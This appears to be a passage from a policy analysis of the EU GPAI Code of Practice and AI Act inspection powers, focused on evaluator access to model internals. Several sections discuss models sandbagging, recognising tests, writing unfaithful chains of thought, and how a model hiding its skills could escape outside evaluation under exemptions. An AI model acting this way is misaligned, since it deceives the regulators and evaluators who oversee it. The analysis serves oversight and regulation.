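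That second worry is reasonable, since a company that expects a regulator to read everything may write less down. But the change also allowed a company to base its decision on one document and send the AI Office another. As a substitute, the chairs added a commitment for companies to explain in the report why they decided to release the model.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belonged to three of the working groups, said the requirements in the third draft "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". It complained that providers had to disclose little more than their contact details. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, blamed the influence of large American technology companies. He warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the Code might merely legitimise what companies already did.

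Industry was also dissatisfied. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* covers an open letter in which twelve associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and its reporting obligations too cumbersome.

In December, the chairs wrote that some respondents had wanted stricter requirements for testing by outsiders and others had wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Under the chairs' compromise, a provider would need an external assessment before release only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own staff.

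### What evaluators were supposed to do

Both 2024 drafts give the same examples of evaluation methods: question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and other adversarial testing, human uplift studies, model organisms, simulations, and proxy evaluations for classified material. A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task, such as planning an attack. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as the 56 models in AuditBench. The final Code keeps this list almost unchanged and adds task-based evaluations.

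Nearly all these methods assess a model by what it does. Researchers studying a model organism may well examine its activations, but the drafts don't mention this. The word "interpretability" appears in neither the November nor the December draft.

The methods were examples, and signatories could use others. In December the chairs defined a state-of-the-art evaluation as one that most AI safety researchers would count among the best indicators of a model's capabilities, propensities or effects. Under this definition, interpretability would have become part of the standard once most researchers trusted it enough, without any change to the text.

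Until then, a provider could have met the standard without looking inside its model. One target was for 80% of the evaluations for the highest level of risk to be state of the art. If a provider ran 20 such evaluations, 16 would have had to be state of the art, and all 16 could have been question sets and red-teaming exercises.

The December draft recognised that a model that fails the hacking tasks may be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. Signatories were to strive for methods that minimise this risk. The chairs suggested ways to bring out hidden abilities, including further training, better prompts, switching off safeguards and access to logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next word. Some of these need more than ordinary chat access. A model that solves the hacking problems after a little extra training probably had much of the skill already, but the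 evaluator learns little if it still fails. The draft did not suggest checking the model's activations.

### How far evaluators could look

In November, the chairs promised evaluators enough "model access" to work to a rigorous scientific standard, without saying what kind. In December, they specified that signatories would gradually extend "grey- and white-box access" to more evaluators, both employees and outsiders, after weighing how this could help or harm the model's security. Grey-box access usually means a partial view of the model, such as its logits but not its activations. The commitment was weak because a provider could have claimed progress by giving one more employee limited access.

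Another passage in the December draft, on documentation, concerned model internals more directly. Where applicable, signatories would have had to describe the architecture of the system around the model, including any "feature inhibition/activation", which appears to mean steering. For instance, if a company suppressed a feature for risky code in a product, it would have had to record this and give the information to the AI Office on request.

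By March, access to model internals had become prominent enough that Microsoft objected to it. Under the final Code, evaluators are to receive adequate access, which can include activations and gradients where appropriate.

Explainability played a much smaller part. Both 2024 drafts list "lack of explainability or transparency" among many factors that can contribute to systemic risk, along with the number of users and a model's access to tools. The final Code has a similar entry. A signatory might therefore be more cautious if nobody understands why its model sometimes ignores instructions. The entry does not oblige anyone to explain an output to a user or an affected person.

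Even the duty to consider such factors was unclear in December. One section said that signatories "commit to considering" them in their risk analysis, but a later one said that they "may" do so.

### Microsoft's objections

The German parliament's lobby register contains two 2025 papers on the Code by Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary, which is registered under the number R002153 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). The company sent both papers to Germany's economics ministry, on 10 February and 8 April (Lobbyregister, 2025). It sent the second nine days after the public deadline for comments on the third draft. The member states had a say in the Code through the European AI Board, so the company had reason to lobby a national ministry.

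The February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objects to a promise to give outside researchers "non-restrictive" access to models after release, but does not mention white-box or grey-box access. Microsoft said that companies normally gave access only to selected assessors, under strict guidelines and with security and confidentiality restrictions. It asked the chairs to recognise alternatives that do not depend on such access, including bug bounties (rewards for people who report faults).

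In April, Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* proposed replacing the "emphasis on white- or grey-box access" in the draft's rules for evaluators with more flexible forms of cooperation, such as letting outsiders contribute to tests that the company runs itself. It also asked for external assessment to be optional both before and after release.

Microsoft's legal argument was that the Act requires providers to evaluate their models but does not prescribe a method, and that Recital 114 allows internal or external testing. The company had criticised the chairs in February for treating recitals on copyright as enforceable obligations, but its own argument was consistent with that criticism because it used the recital only to interpret an article. Its reading of Article 55 is fair, but Article 56 called for a code that spells out how to assess risks,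 so the drafters could hardly avoid being more specific than the Act.

Microsoft's practical argument was that the science of evaluation was young, few outsiders were qualified to assess these risks, and there were no standards for judging such assessors. It concluded that compulsory external testing would use up scarce resources without a clear benefit. Küsters and CAIDP could have answered that the field would stay small as long as companies decided who got in. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, lobbied for the Code to require testing by qualified and independent third parties, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025).

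Microsoft got only part of what it asked for. The final Code commits signatories to external evaluation before release, with exceptions, and does not rule out access to model internals. The two papers represent only Microsoft's views and do not show that the company caused any particular change.

### Should the Code have prescribed interpretability?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final text. He hoped interpretability could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and he urged other companies to invest in it. But he opposed making it compulsory at that stage because the methods were so immature that it was unclear what a law should require. He proposed that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability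 to test models before release. The essay was about lawmakers in general and did not discuss the Code.

To illustrate his objection, suppose the Code had told providers to "apply interpretability methods" before release. A provider could have trained a single probe on one layer, found nothing and reported that it had complied. A more precise rule, such as one requiring a sparse autoencoder, would have required every provider to use a tool that helped little in AuditBench a year later.

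The chairs had reasoned similarly about safety mitigations in December. They wrote that a fixed set of measures might become outdated or even counterproductive, and that they preferred to judge providers by outcomes. Microsoft likewise warned against locking in current approaches to risk assessment.

Access to internals also creates a security risk. Under the December draft, signatories were to protect unreleased weights against well-resourced thieves and limit how many people have direct access to them. Every additional evaluator with white-box access makes that harder. A provider can reduce the risk by running the evaluator's code on its own computers and returning only the activations, so that the weights stay there. This takes engineering time, and the evaluator has to trust that the activations come from the right model.

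These arguments are strong against prescribing a method but weaker against a right of access. A rule that gives qualified evaluators access to activations does not have to settle which technique works best, because the evaluators can choose one and switch as the field develops. Without access, they can't find out whether a new technique works on the models that matter most. Independence without access would not be enough, because an outside evaluator who sees only the wrong answers to the hacking problems is as uncertain about the cause as the company's own staff.

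Amodei's disclosure proposal would have required even less work. The December draft already required signatories to report the results of their risk assessments to the AI Office for each model. The chairs could have added a question about what the company had examined inside the model and what it had found. A company that had examined nothing could have said so in one sentence, and the AI Office would have learned how common such examinations were.

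## What the final Code says about looking inside models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* is a 40-page text for providers of models with systemic risk. The final Code requires these companies to tell the AI Office what access their evaluators had to a model. This may reveal much of what they examined inside the model, which the Code does not directly require them to report.

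The word "interpretability" does not appear in the chapter. "Activations" and "gradients" appear once each, in the same sentence of an appendix. The chapter mentions chains of thought seven times.

Measure 3.2, the main duty to evaluate models, requires signatories to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as its access to tools) or effects. Some testing must be open-ended, so that evaluators can find unexpected behaviour. The measure's examples of methods are almost the same as in the drafts, and none involves analysing a model's internals.

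Providers may go beyond the examples. The glossary defines a model evaluation broadly, as a technique for assessing systemic risk, so a provider that trained a probe to detect deliberate failure could report the result as a model evaluation. But Measure 3.2 itself contains no instruction to try this.

### Access to activations, "as appropriate"

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", chains of thought and other technical details. The list also includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The list does not mention weights, but an evaluator can train a probe or try steering without having a copy of them.

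The glossary defines "including" to mean that whatever follows the word is the minimum. On its own, this definition would entitle every evaluation team to activations. The words "as appropriate" weaken that entitlement, because a provider can argue that a particular evaluation doesn't need activations.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a way to settle such questions. It covers a different commitment, on who within a company is responsible for risk, but it interprets the Code the way lawyers interpret EU legislation. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and purpose, proportionality, and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have a practical effect.

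The ordinary meaning of "as appropriate" leaves the choice open, but the context narrows it, because the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider therefore can't withhold activations merely because sharing them is inconvenient. Under the principle of *effet utile*, access to activations must sometimes be appropriate, since the drafters would otherwise have listed them for nothing.

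The strength of an evaluator's claim to see a model's activations depends on the evaluation. If she asks the model how to cultivate a dangerous virus and it explains correctly, she has little use for them. Her claim is much stronger if the model fails hacking problems and she suspects that it is failing on purpose.

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators also get relevant training data where appropriate. In the audit of the model with a hidden motive, training data were more useful than activations. Evaluators must also have enough time, and the appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside organisations, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

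A provider must weigh the security risks of deeper access and take suitable precautions. Charnock and colleagues think providers can probably manage these risks with restricted interfaces, confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts. More elaborate techniques, such as sealed computing environments that hide the model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the provider, probably need to become more efficient before providers can rely on them at scale.

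### What outside evaluators get

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. These evaluators must receive adequate access under Appendix 3.4, so they too can examine activations where appropriate. They must protect confidential information, and anyone who might gain access to unreleased weights must pass a background check. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission.

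One of the two exceptions lets a company do without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. This may make the exception harder to use, because a company could hardly claim that it found nobody if several evaluators are rated as qualified.

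The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must either have risks the provider has already found acceptable or have been on the market before the Code. The new model may score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

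A model that hides its hacking skill would score low on the benchmarks and might therefore escape outside evaluation. The Code offers some protection, because the provider must run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which presumably brings in the Code's rules against deception during tests, and must add a safety margin for measurement errors. But the provider decides whether its model is safe enough to skip outside evaluation, and a successful deception would still mislead it.

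The provider must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's capabilities and propensities. The appendix assumes this visibility for every model the provider developed itself. That is generous, since Anthropic developed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still needed steering experiments to find out that some of the model's good behaviour probably depended on recognising tests.

Each Model Report must describe the access that internal and external evaluators received. If a provider gave nobody access to activations, a complete description should make this clear. The AI Office could then ask why, and compare practices across providers. The report must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, so a provider that examined activations as part of its evaluations would have to report what it found.

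### Models that might deceive their evaluators

Appendix 3.2 provides the strongest argument for looking inside models, although it does not mention activations. It requires providers to use at least state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations", and gives sandbagging as the example. The glossary's definition of deception explicitly covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms.

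The appendix suggests much the same remedies as the December draft, such as better prompts and further training. If these fail to bring out a skill, it may still be well hidden. Because the duty is to minimise the risk of deception, not just to try the suggested remedies, the obvious next step is to examine the model's activations.

The glossary comes close to saying so in its definition of an evaluation's internal validity, which means that the result is accurate for the test conditions and free from methodological errors. A provider may show this by, for example, using large enough samples, controlling for other influences or using "transparency-increasing techniques". The glossary's example of such a technique is reasoning traces that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings' and legible by evaluators".

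In the Code, then, "inner workings" refers to text that the model writes. But the text has to represent those workings, and reading it can't show that it does. An evaluator could test this by changing something in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, as in the experiment with the reward for even numbers, or by comparing the text with the model's activations. The passage is only an example of how to show validity, so a provider may choose another method.

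The word "explainability" appears once in the final Code, in Appendix 1.3.3. This appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk and, like the drafts, includes a lack of explainability. Providers use the list when they decide which risks their model poses beyond the four they must always assess.

### Chains of thought do much of the work

Activations appear only in the provisions on access for evaluation teams, while chains of thought appear in several stages of a model's life:

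- Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, suggests that providers watch aspects of a model that outsiders can't see, such as hidden chains of thought.
- Measure 5.1, on safeguards, suggests filtering out training data that might teach a model to write unfaithful chains of thought. It also mentions emerging techniques for "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning".
- Measure 7.5 requires providers to report changes that matter for managing systemic risks, and gives a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans as an example.

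The preference for chains of thought is understandable. They are in ordinary language, so an official at the AI Office can read them without first training a probe, and sharing them creates less of a security risk than sharing model internals. The drafters also recognised that a chain of thought can be unfaithful (Measure 5.1) and can become unreadable (Measure 7.5).

The Code offers less help if one of these things happens. A provider that finds its model's reasoning harder to read should tell the AI Office, but no clause then requires it to examine activations instead. The provider would have to infer that from its general duties to use state-of-the-art evaluations and to minimise deception.

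The difference is clearest after release. To support monitoring, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the chains of thought of both. The measure does not mention activations, gradients or logits, so an evaluator who suspects the released model of sandbagging can read the text it produces but has no clear claim to that further information.

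An outside researcher gets more freedom to publish than many have had before. A company may not retaliate against her for publishing her findings if she follows certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The company may choose how to provide access. She can compute the activations herself if it lets her download the weights, but if it offers only an interface, she can get them only if the company adds that function.

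Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3.5 both exempt models that count as similarly safe or safer. A model that gained this status by hiding its abilities could therefore go without outside evaluation both before and after release.

### How "state of the art" could make internal analysis a duty

The Code could come to require the analysis of models' internals without any change to its text, because its glossary defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

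Companies therefore determine best practice among themselves, but they don't control the state of the art, which a university laboratory could also advance. The December 2024 draft tied the standard to the opinion of most AI safety researchers, but the final definition doesn't require a majority.

Suppose that in 2027 researchers publish a method that reads activations and reliably detects deliberate failure, even in models that further training does not expose. The Code would then apply to a provider as follows:

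1. Under Appendix 3.2, the provider must use at least state-of-the-art techniques against deception when it evaluates a new model. The new method is at the forefront of research, so the provider has to use it or something at least as good.
2. Evaluators need activations to apply the method, so access to them becomes appropriate under Appendix 3.4, for outsiders as well as employees.
3. For a model already on the market, Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The examples of such grounds include developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods".
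4. The provider must base the update on a full risk assessment, in which it can reuse only those earlier parts that are still appropriate. It would struggle to defend reusing hacking tests that the new method had shown to be easy to fool.

Measure 7.6 allows "a reasonable amount of time" for such an update, with no fixed deadline. But a provider must in any case update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, so it could not ignore a new method for long.

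The recitals support this interpretation. Under one, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Under another, the chapter should be interpreted in light of its purpose, so that it remains effective and "future-proof".

This route matters because a formal amendment would be slow and uncertain. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version. A signatory that disliked a new rule on interpretability could decline to sign the update, but it has already signed the clauses on the state of the art.

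### Is white-box access already state of the art?

A weakness of this interpretation is that someone must decide what the forefront is. Charnock and colleagues match three levels of access to the glossary, treating black-box access as best practice, grey-box as the state of the art, and white-box as "more innovative", meaning beyond the state of the art. If they are right, a duty to be "at least" state of the art does not yet require white-box access.

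They acknowledge that these standards may change, and their grey-box level can already include limited access to activations. They also recommend white-box access in some situations, such as when a model is far more capable than earlier ones or when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation.

The access that companies give outsiders fits their ranking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. But such access mainly shows what companies accept, which is how the glossary defines best practice. The state of the art also includes research that companies have not yet adopted, and it applies to their own evaluation teams too. Anthropic's staff used white-box methods before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recommended making them standard. White-box analysis of test awareness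 is therefore plausibly already state of the art for a company's own teams.

For many other purposes, interpretability is not at the forefront. In AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, simple techniques such as prefilling found more than the white-box tools did. A provider that used the best of these techniques could reasonably say it was at the forefront. The Code does not require interpretability for its own sake, so a provider would need it only if it revealed something that other methods miss.

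Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, that compliance still depends partly on the providers' own criteria, including their views on what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She says that nobody compels them to disclose these choices as choices. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the research organisation GovAI, likewise finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks. It adds that differences in methods and reporting formats make evaluations hard to compare.

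Martino Lena's claim about disclosure goes a little too far for signatories. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk. If they rely on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method to comply with the Code, they must also be able to justify choosing it. The AI Office can ask for these records. However, a provider only has to justify the methods it chose, so if it never considered examining activations, its records might not mention them.

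The AI Office can also help define the forefront. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on the state of the art in embedded evaluations. These give outside evaluators extended, employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents. The call asks what access would be appropriate and gives examples such as training data, monitoring systems and models used only inside the company. It does not mention activations, though an evaluator with employee-like access might well be able to examine them.

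### How much testing is proportionate?

Even a state-of-the-art method could be too much to demand. The AI Act requires codes of practice to be proportionate to the risks, and proportionality is also a general principle of EU law. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply the principle to AI testing. Several of them work for the AI Office, but they express their personal views. They set out three conditions:

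- **Suitable:** the evaluation provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- **Necessary:** no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome.
- **Balanced:** the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

The burden includes money, staff time and intrusiveness. Mougan and colleagues cite access to sensitive model components as an example of intrusiveness, so needing access to activations counts against an evaluation from the start.

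A method that reads activations can still pass this test if it finds more than less intrusive methods do. Suppose further training exposes 7 out of 10 models known to hide a hacking skill. If reading activations also exposes 7, it is not necessary, because it requires more intrusive access. If it exposes 9, it is necessary for that level of effectiveness, because nothing less burdensome achieves it. The regulator then has to judge whether catching two more models in ten justifies the extra burden, which it may well do for models that could help attack a power grid.

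The burden also depends on who runs the evaluation. A company's own staff can usually record activations without giving anyone new access, so the burden is mainly time and computing. Giving an outsider access adds security risks. Mougan and colleagues say that regulators should consider how far a provider's constraints are "self-inflicted". A company that built its systems without a safe way to share activations would therefore have a weaker excuse.

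Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with tests that need few resources, because a model that fails a simplified task is unlikely to manage a harder one in the real world. They illustrate this with three sets of cybersecurity tests. The set that needs the fewest resources points the model to the vulnerable lines of code, so failure is informative, while the set that needs the most uses many realistic cases. If the first test is inconclusive or suggests a higher risk, evaluators move on to a more demanding one.

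The first step of this approach is risky if the model may be sandbagging, because a deliberate failure looks like a lack of skill. Mougan and colleagues do require the failure to be convincing and unambiguous. It is neither if the model shows signs of recognising tests, which would give an evaluator good reason to continue. The precautionary principle, which applies when the scientific evidence is incomplete, would also support continuing.

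Proportionality therefore limits the argument from the state of the art to particular cases. A provider will rarely have to examine activations when a model openly shows a dangerous ability or is clearly weak. The case for doing so is strongest for a highly capable model whose test results are reliable only if it performed as well as it could.

### Who receives the information

Most of what a provider learns about its model's risks goes to the AI Office. The next table shows who receives what under the Safety and Security chapter and the Transparency chapter.

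| Recipient | Information | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | the provider's full safety and security framework | within five business days of its approval |
| AI Office | a Model Report | by the model's release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| AI Office | details of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards | on request |
| Companies that build on the model | documentation on matters such as intended uses and technical requirements | proactively, and within 14 days |
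| The public | summaries of the framework and the Model Report | if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
| Affected persons | no explanation | – |

The provider may remove passages from the AI Office's copy of the Model Report only if national security laws require it. If it delays the report, it must immediately send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. For each relevant evaluation, the full report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. The report does not have to contain samples of activations. An official could use the input and output samples to check whether a model really failed a hacking problem, but would have to rely on the provider's account of what a probe found.

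The Transparency chapter covers documentation, most of which concerns basic facts about the model. These include its architecture, size, forms of input and output, training data and energy use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks who each item is for. Providers proactively give some items to companies that want to build on the model, and give others to the AI Office or national authorities only on request. The chapter encourages providers to consider publishing the documentation but doesn't require it.

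The maker of a recruitment tool would not learn from the form why the model ranked one nurse below another. The Code mentions people like the rejected nurse only as possible sources of information. Providers can survey the public or talk to affected stakeholders to learn about a model's effects, but the Code does not require them to explain anything in return.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises what it calls the Code's "fundamental rights gap". The paper argues that a risk should count as systemic if it grows with a model's capabilities, even if less capable models pose it too. Large-scale discrimination could then qualify. If it did, the provider would have to assess and reduce the risk, which would help nurses with foreign diplomas as a group. An individual nurse would still have to use other laws to ask the hospital for an explanation.

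### When a model has caused harm

The Code's rules on serious incidents come closest to requiring an explanation of a particular output. Measure 9.2 requires the provider to analyse the root cause of an incident, describing the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to those outputs, "including the inputs used and any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations".

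If a model helped someone break into a hospital's network, for instance, the provider would report what the person had typed, what the model had answered and why the filters had not stopped it. The measure does not mention activations, but it refers to "factors" in general, and the list after "including" is a minimum. The AI Office could therefore argue that a proper analysis sometimes has to cover the model's internals, as Anthropic's did in the case of the leaked answer. Inputs and outputs would often be enough, especially if a safeguard was switched off.

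The provider has between two and 15 days to send an initial report, depending on the type of harm. Damage to critical infrastructure has the shortest deadline. The root-cause analysis is due by the final report, which the provider must send within 60 days after resolving the incident.

Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination by a recruitment tool could therefore lead to a report and an analysis of the underlying model's role. The report must identify the victim or the affected group, but it goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, not to the victim.

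### Legal force and signatories

A company that signs the Code promises to follow it, but can withdraw its signature at any time. It would still have to meet its duties under the AI Act. The European Union's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* allows providers to rely on an approved code to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is available.

The AI Office and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms, such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

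xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has therefore accepted the clauses on activations, gradients and outside evaluators, but must find another way to show that it meets the Act's duties on documentation and copyright. By January 2026, Meta had declined to sign, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

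The European Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the Code. In 2025 it said it would treat companies that had just signed as acting in good faith if they needed time to implement everything. Other providers can expect more requests for information and model access. They must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. In such a comparison, a company that denies its evaluators access to activations would have to explain why it departs from Appendix 3.4.

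## The Commission's inspection powers and their first use in 2026

The Code's access clauses help evaluators whom a provider employs or invites, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models on the EU market, including those of companies that never signed the Code. Under its procedural rules, this access may extend to the weights. All the enforcement steps it made public between August and early December were written questions.

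### Four powers

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) spreads the powers over four articles.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | request documentation and other information | it needs the information to assess compliance |
| 92 | evaluate a model and demand access to it | the information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
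| 93 | request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | the measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | the provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can fine a provider for refusing access or for giving misleading answers, even if its model turns out to be harmless. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the €15 million limit is higher than the turnover-based one. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts a year later, in August 2027 (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*).

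Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. Written answers from the provider are not enough. The article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, though the Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal as proportionate if nobody had tested the model. A provider can also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

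### Does Article 92 reach weights and activations?

Article 92 does not mention weights. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows access through APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code is the program that engineers write, whereas training produces the weights. A provider could argue that the legislators deliberately left out weights when they named source code.

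That argument is weak, because the article gives source code only as an example, and an evaluator would learn very little from source code alone. The same program can run a harmless model and one trained to sabotage its developer, because the two differ only in their weights.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the inspection procedure. Access may cover source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may include everything the provider's own employees can reach, and the regulation does not limit access to that.

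Unlike the Code, the regulation does not name activations or gradients. This hardly matters, because an examiner with the weights and enough computing power can obtain both. The phrase about the system state probably also covers recording activations and steering. The regulation does not define the phrase, so it could also refer to the files and memory that an agent works with.

A provider could still challenge the list in court. An implementing regulation may specify how a law applies but may not add to it, so the Court of Justice might have to decide whether Article 92 itself covers weights. The Commission would probably win, because "technical means and tools" is a broad phrase and one purpose of the article is to investigate systemic risks, which include loss of control and can't always be judged from a model's answers.

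Proportionality is a more practical limit. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the Commission would have trouble justifying a demand for a model's weights when the model's answers are enough for the evaluation.

Once the Commission has decided what access it needs, the provider may not undermine the evaluation with technical restrictions. The decision can set minimum speeds, so that the provider can't offer an interface too slow to finish the tests. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging as far as necessary for a sound and confidential evaluation. Otherwise the provider could see the test questions and train its next model on them.

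### When the Commission may evaluate a model

The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk in order to investigate such risks, and in that case Article 92 does not require it to send questions first.

Suppose a provider reports that its model fails most hacking problems, and an official suspects that the model is hiding its skill. The AI Office could request the test records. If these contained only wrong answers, they would not show whether the official was right, and the office could then evaluate the model itself. It could also evaluate the model without first requesting the records, by treating the suspected skill as a possible systemic risk. Either way, it must consult the member states' AI Board but does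 not need the Board's consent. Its request for access to the model must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt an investigation by issuing a qualified alert. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority and must set out the relevant facts and reasons. With the support of one third of its members (20 of 60), the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider.

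### Who may carry out the evaluation

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. To select these experts, the Commission can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, issue an open call, keep a standing list or use a procurement procedure.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts the expert had with the provider, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. Earlier work for the Commission is also a factor. These checks are sensible but can make it harder to appoint people with relevant experience. Few people outside the companies have examined the inside of a leading model, and many of those who have did so under an agreement with its developer. An organisation that tested one company's model in spring might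 therefore face doubts about its independence when the Commission wanted help with a competitor's model in autumn. The regulation does not make any of these factors an automatic bar, so the Commission has some room to appoint experienced people.

Providers can object to an expert by submitting reasoned observations, but they have no veto. Under its rules for the panel, the European Commission pays members who take on tasks for the AI Office and requires them to be independent of all providers.

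### Article 78 and the protection of secrets

Article 78 requires everyone who applies the AI Act to protect trade secrets and intellectual property, including source code. Authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary", and must keep the data secure and delete them when no longer needed. The implementing regulation extends these duties to outside experts. Before appointing one, the Commission must check that the expert has security protocols or access to them.

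These rules mainly govern what happens to confidential material once the Commission has it. A provider cannot refuse access merely by calling its weights a trade secret, much as Dun & Bradstreet could not keep its scoring method from the competent authority or court. But the provider could argue that a particular demand goes beyond what is strictly necessary.

CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, asked for "significant improvements" to the draft regulation, including better safeguards for the integrity and security of models. The security concern is reasonable, but the Commission can have its experts work on the provider's own infrastructure. If a probe runs just as well there, the strict necessity requirement counts against moving the model's weights.

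CCIA Europe also asked for stronger rights of defence. Under the final text, a provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings with confidential passages removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the unredacted file, but may not show it to the company that hired them.

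The European Commission also gave itself the power to order interim measures before it opens proceedings. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market based on a prima facie finding that the provider broke the Act. Articles 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so a provider might well contest an order that blocks its launch.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

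### The requests of 24 August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests two weeks later. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

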